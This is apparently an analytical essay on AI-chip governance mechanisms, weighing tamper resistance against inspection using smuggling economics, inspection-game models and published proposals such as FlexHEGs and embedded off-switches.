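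The defender can also respond to a known violation by cutting off suppliers, adding its own computing power or renegotiating an agreement. If a year of known use does one unit of harm and a year of hidden use does 1.5, the smuggled chip does 5.3 units, the altered chip 5.4 and an undetectably altered chip 6. At these discovery rates, tampering is worse for the defender only if a hidden year does at least a third more harm than a known one.

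For a large training run, proportional loss is a poor assumption, because most of the harm may come when the model is finished. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose. If the critical time is three months, a discovery rate of 1.5 per year, which would be very high for tampering, gives only a 31% chance of discovery in time, so a chip that prevents the violation has a clear advantage. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* about violations so serious that nobody could recover from them or punish them afterwards.

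The third drawback is false assurance. CNAS suggests that the US Commerce Department could reward secure designs with easier access to export markets, and O'Gara and colleagues think reliable monitoring might reduce the need to extend export controls to more countries. A government that followed this advice would allow chip sales it would otherwise have blocked. If someone then found a hidden way around the mechanism, buyers could also use these extra chips without limits. Ansari adds that a false sense of security can delay work on something better.

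None of this raises the break-even, because the attacker does not bear the defender's losses. Raising the cost of altering a chip from $19,000 to $30,000 does no more to divert the base-case attacker, however much the defender fears hidden use. The defender's losses do affect whether hardening the chip up to the break-even is worthwhile, and how far to go beyond the best estimate of the break-even in case that estimate is too low.

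The second question matters because chip designs change slowly. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that adding new security hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. A designer therefore has to forecast smuggling prices about four to eight years ahead, even though the price of one server more than doubled in six months of 2026. If prices stay high, a chip hardened so that tampering costs $18,600 will be too easy to alter, and nobody can add much resistance to chips already sold. If governments allowed more legal sales, prices could collapse and the extra hardening would be wasted.

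### Three objections to a harder chip

Attackers switch routes when tampering becomes too expensive. Suppose tampering costs $5,000 per chip and a designer raises the cost to $18,600. The base-case attacker's cheapest option rises from about $10,700 to $14,400 per chip-year, so an attacker willing to bear a fixed total cost gets about a quarter less computing. The attacker still gets the rest, but some or all of it now comes from smuggling, which is easier to detect. The higher cost and easier detection may be worth having, but further hardening adds nothing against that attacker.

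The best reply to this objection is that the other routes may close. If the supply of chips without governing mechanisms runs out, or customs officers get much better at finding them, the break-even rises and the extra hardening matters. Hardening is therefore worth more as part of a plan that also makes smuggling and rental harder. A designer who expects both to stay easy has little reason to harden chips beyond the current break-even.

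The second objection is that detection may be cheaper. Hardening raises the cost of every chip, including those whose owners would never tamper with them. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. For a million chips at $30,000 each, even a 1% increase comes to $300 million. If owners would otherwise alter 1% of those chips, the defender pays $30,000 for each alteration prevented.

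Inspections could achieve the same result for less money. Suppose the million chips are spread across 100 data centres, and inspectors examine 28 random chips at each one every year with a test that detects half of the altered ones. If 1% of the chips at a site are altered, this adds 0.14 per year to the discovery rate, for a total of 0.19. That brings the break-even to about zero when discovery ends use. If examining each chip costs $2,000, an invented figure, four years of inspections cost about $22 million.

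Those savings depend on access, a random sample and a test that detects the attacker's method. An owner who altered only 0.1% of its chips would face a tenth of the added risk.

Hardening also adds operating costs, which an estimate given as a percentage of the purchase price may leave out. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones, according to figures cited by Petrie and Aarne. Such faults are harder to repair in an enclosure that technicians cannot open. One remedy is to seal in spare chips, but the buyer has to pay for those too.

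Hardening and detection can reinforce each other, however. If a harder chip takes more people to alter, more people can report the scheme. Ten insiders, each with an independent 2% chance per year of talking, add about 0.2 to the annual discovery rate, enough to remove the base-case attacker's reason to tamper. But Petrie and Aarne point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in deceptive technical changes. The example shows that a company can recruit a large team for such work, so an analyst should not assume that every insider is likely to talk.

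The third objection is that a state may accept exposure. It can protect the chips from seizure and tolerate diplomatic protests, so better detection changes neither its costs nor its break-even. The designer then has to rely on tamper resistance, but needs less of it per chip than against a firm that can hide and is afraid of being caught. The break-even is $15,000 for the state and as much as $27,600 for the firm.

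A state may find it easier to reach even that lower figure, because it can spread development costs over many chips. If development were the only cost, a tampering method would have to cost $1.5 billion to develop to keep the cost at $15,000 per chip for an owner of 100,000 chips. Defences that force the attacker to repeat difficult work on each chip are safer, because the attacker's cost per chip then falls more slowly with scale.

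One such defence is a tamper response, which permanently disables the chip when it detects an intrusion. If a third of attempts trigger it, the ruined $30,000 chips add $15,000 to the cost of each working one. That alone matches the break-even for a state with nothing to fear from detection. However, the state's engineers would probably trigger it less often with practice. Accidental triggers would also destroy honest owners' chips. At a rate of 0.1% per year, 1,000 out of a million chips would be destroyed annually, a loss of $30 million.

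### How owners respond to inspection

The calculations so far treat the discovery rate as fixed. In practice, an inspector decides how often to look, and an owner decides whether to tamper partly by guessing how often the inspector will look. Inspection games model this contest mathematically. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, introduces them with the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport.

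Suppose the fare is f, the fine is b and checking one passenger costs e. If inspectors never checked, nobody would pay, and if they checked everyone, everyone would pay and the checks would earn nothing. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, both behave randomly. Inspectors check a share f/b of passengers, so paying and dodging are equally expensive on average. A share e/b of passengers dodge the fare, so the fines just cover the cost of checking. With invented values of €3 for the fare, €60 for the fine and €1.50 for each check, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% dodge the fare.

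Doubling the fare doubles the share of passengers checked but leaves the share of dodgers at 2.5%, because each side's behaviour depends on the other side's costs. Doubling the fine halves both shares.

This reasoning suggests that partially hardening chips may achieve less than it seems to. A harder chip makes successful tampering less profitable, much as a lower fare makes fare dodging less profitable. The regulator can then deter owners with fewer inspections, and if it is short of money, it will probably carry out fewer. If it cuts back as far as the model predicts, owners tamper as often as before, and the only gain is the money saved on inspections. Hardening stops tampering even without inspections once altering a chip costs more than the other routes. Below that threshold, the regulator needs to keep up its inspections for hardening to reduce tampering.

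Inspectors also do worse than the model predicts if owners know they are coming. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. A data-centre owner who has to approve visas or site passes gets much more warning.

In a second model, Avenhaus considers a state bound by an arms control treaty. The state gets nothing for compliance, gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. It complies if the probability of escaping detection is less than

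1 / (1 + d/b)

The inspector needs to detect more than half of violations if the gain equals the loss, and 80% if the gain is four times the loss.

For an attacker who would otherwise smuggle, d and b should measure the difference from smuggling. Suppose altering a chip costs $15,000 and the owner keeps the chip even if the tampering is discovered. Compared with what a smuggler can expect, the owner is about $12,600 better off if the tampering goes undetected and about $7,400 worse off if it is discovered. Under the formula, deterring tampering then requires a chance of escape below 37%. Over four years, that means a discovery rate above 0.25 per year, the same as for smuggling. An attacker deterred from tampering may still smuggle instead.

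False alarms make deterrence harder. In Avenhaus's model, an inspector who knew that the state was complying would prefer not to inspect, since the only possible result is a costly false alarm. But if the inspector stays home, the state has a reason to cheat. Provided the inspections would otherwise deter it, the state cheats with probability

1 / [1 + (G/e) × (s/α)]

where e is now the cost of a false alarm to the inspector, G is how much better off the inspector is for catching a violation than for missing it, s is the test's sensitivity and α is its false alarm rate. If G is ten times e, a test with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 5% leaves a 1% chance of cheating. If the false alarm rate is 50%, so that the test is no better than guessing, the chance is 9%.

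The inspector can avoid this problem by announcing a policy and sticking to it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this leadership in *Inspection Games*, a survey of the field. In the model with false alarms, an inspector can induce full compliance by committing to a sufficiently sensitive test and accepting the false alarms it produces. A chip regulator could commit through a law that sets a minimum number of random inspections and protects their budget. Without such a law, years of clean results would tempt the regulator to stop inspecting.

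The number of inspections left matters too, because owners can count. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has m inspections to use over n periods. In the simplest version, the owner wants to violate once, and the inspector catches the violation only by inspecting in the same period. If the penalty is b times the gain from an undetected violation, the owner's expected gain, as a share of the full gain, is

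C(n-1, m) / [C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m-1) + ... + C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. Over 12 months, with a penalty equal to the gain, one inspection leaves the owner with 85% of the gain on average. Three leave 55% and six leave 18%. Making the penalty four times the gain cuts the figure for three inspections from 55% to 22%.

If the inspector commits to the best random schedule, the owner behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. An owner should therefore never know that the year's last inspection is over. The regulator could draw each visit's date independently, so that one inspection does not make another less likely.

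Von Stengel's model fits reversible changes, such as firmware that an owner can swap back before a visit. A cut enclosure or an edited circuit stays altered, so inspectors can still find it later, and even a very late check can deter this kind of tampering. Suppose nobody could detect the alteration while the chip was in service, but owners had to hand in every retired chip for an examination certain to reveal it. The expected sanction would be the full $20,000, and the break-even would fall from $27,600 to about $7,600. This would work only if owners could not claim that altered chips had been lost, and if they still feared punishment four years later.

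### Four views on how hard a chip should be

Published proposals set very different standards for governed chips, partly because they have different attackers in mind.

The base case broadly supports Ansari's preference for using tamper evidence against states, provided they let inspectors in and fear exposure. A modest rise in the discovery rate can then remove their reason to tamper. If a state accepts exposure and keeps its chips, tamper evidence leaves the break-even at $15,000. In that case, Ansari's argument that physical attacks scale badly is more useful than the comparison with nuclear inspections, because it gives a reason to think tamper resistance could reach that figure.

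O'Gara and colleagues argue that protection against tampering may need an "unusually high level of reliability", because covert evasion could bring large economic or military advantages. The first two rows of the table of cases support this. An attacker who fears exposure but expects to stay hidden will spend $9,000 to $12,600 more per chip than the money figures suggest. But a large military advantage increases how much the attacker will pay for computing by any route, so it does not by itself raise the break-even if smuggling offers the same advantage. It matters most when tampering is the only route left.

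They also note that the microscopes and ion beams used in physical attacks are getting cheaper, so a chip's resistance to tampering may decline during its life. Replacing designs every few years and varying them would limit what an attacker gains from each successful method. An analyst should therefore compare the break-even with the expected cost of tampering late in the chip's service life, as well as on the day of sale.

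Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, set the most ambitious standard. In this design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip is doing and can enforce rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want the design to resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries". They are concerned with actors that punishment cannot deter, such as terrorist groups that don't care about it and powerful states that can withstand it. They concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

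Petrie and Aarne's technical report is closer to Ansari's position than this suggests. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what a chip has done, and call for a self-disabling enclosure only when the chip must guarantee what its owner will do in future. An owner could openly break such a guarantee, and a broken seal would not stop them. Petrie and Aarne also say a system need not resist every attack, as long as most actors would lose more than they gain by circumventing it.

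It is uncertain whether any enclosure could meet the higher standard. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest rating under a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. Designers need that cost to compare with the break-even, so paid attack trials should measure it before anyone claims that a chip is secure against states.

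*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design that spreads thousands of locks across the chip instead of relying on one enclosure. An attacker has to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits they control. Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks each lock may need more transistors once designers add protection against attackers who read secrets from a circuit's power use or disrupt it with voltage changes. Even if each lock were three times as large, the total would be only about 1.5%.

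The main opponent in that proposal is a covert, non-state project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. For 10,000 chips, that is $100,000 per chip, more than five times the base-case break-even, so the project would do better to smuggle. Tampering would become competitive only if the budget covered about 54,000 chips. A chip that could withstand a $1 billion attack would therefore be harder than the base case requires against a 10,000-chip attacker, but about right against a much larger one or if smuggling no longer worked. Having to repeat the physical attack on each chip also helps against the proposal's second opponent, a state that attacks openly. A flaw common to all the locks would remove that advantage, so the proposal mixes several lock designs.

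### Choosing between hardening and detection

Detection deters tampering by exposing the attacker to sanctions and by ending its use of the chip. If both apply, inspections can reduce the break-even to zero. If only sanctions apply, inspections in the example cannot reduce it below $7,600, and the designer has to supply the remaining resistance. If only loss of the chip applies, as with a shell company that has no assets but operates where police will seize hardware, a discovery rate of about 0.22 is enough to reduce the break-even to zero. If neither applies, spending on detection may help the defender prepare a response but will not deter tampering.

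The decision table uses the base-case prices. Where inspectors have no access, it uses a working range of 0.01 to 0.1 per year for the discovery rate. Access means random visits with a test that can detect the attacker's method, so an owner exploiting a software flaw that inspectors cannot see belongs in a row without access.

| Attacker | Can inspectors get in? | Does discovery end use? | Break-even tampering cost | What to do first |
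|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears exposure | Yes | Yes | About $0 once the discovery rate reaches 0.19 | Fund random inspections and tamper evidence; add little hardening |
| Fears exposure | Yes | No | At least $7,600, however good detection is | Inspect, and harden to the break-even that remains |
| Fears exposure | No | Yes | $10,900 to $25,700 | Harden towards the upper figure; improve remote checks and rewards for informers |
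| Fears exposure | No | No | $21,000 to $26,900 | Harden; better detection helps only through sanctions |
| Has no sanction to fear | Yes | Yes | About $0 once the discovery rate reaches 0.22 | Inspect often and remove altered chips quickly |
| Has no sanction to fear | No | Yes | $7,100 to $14,100 | Harden; secure a legal way to seize chips or cut them off |
| Has no sanction to fear | Yes or no | No | $15,000 | Use tamper response and locks that must be defeated chip by chip, or do not supply the chips |
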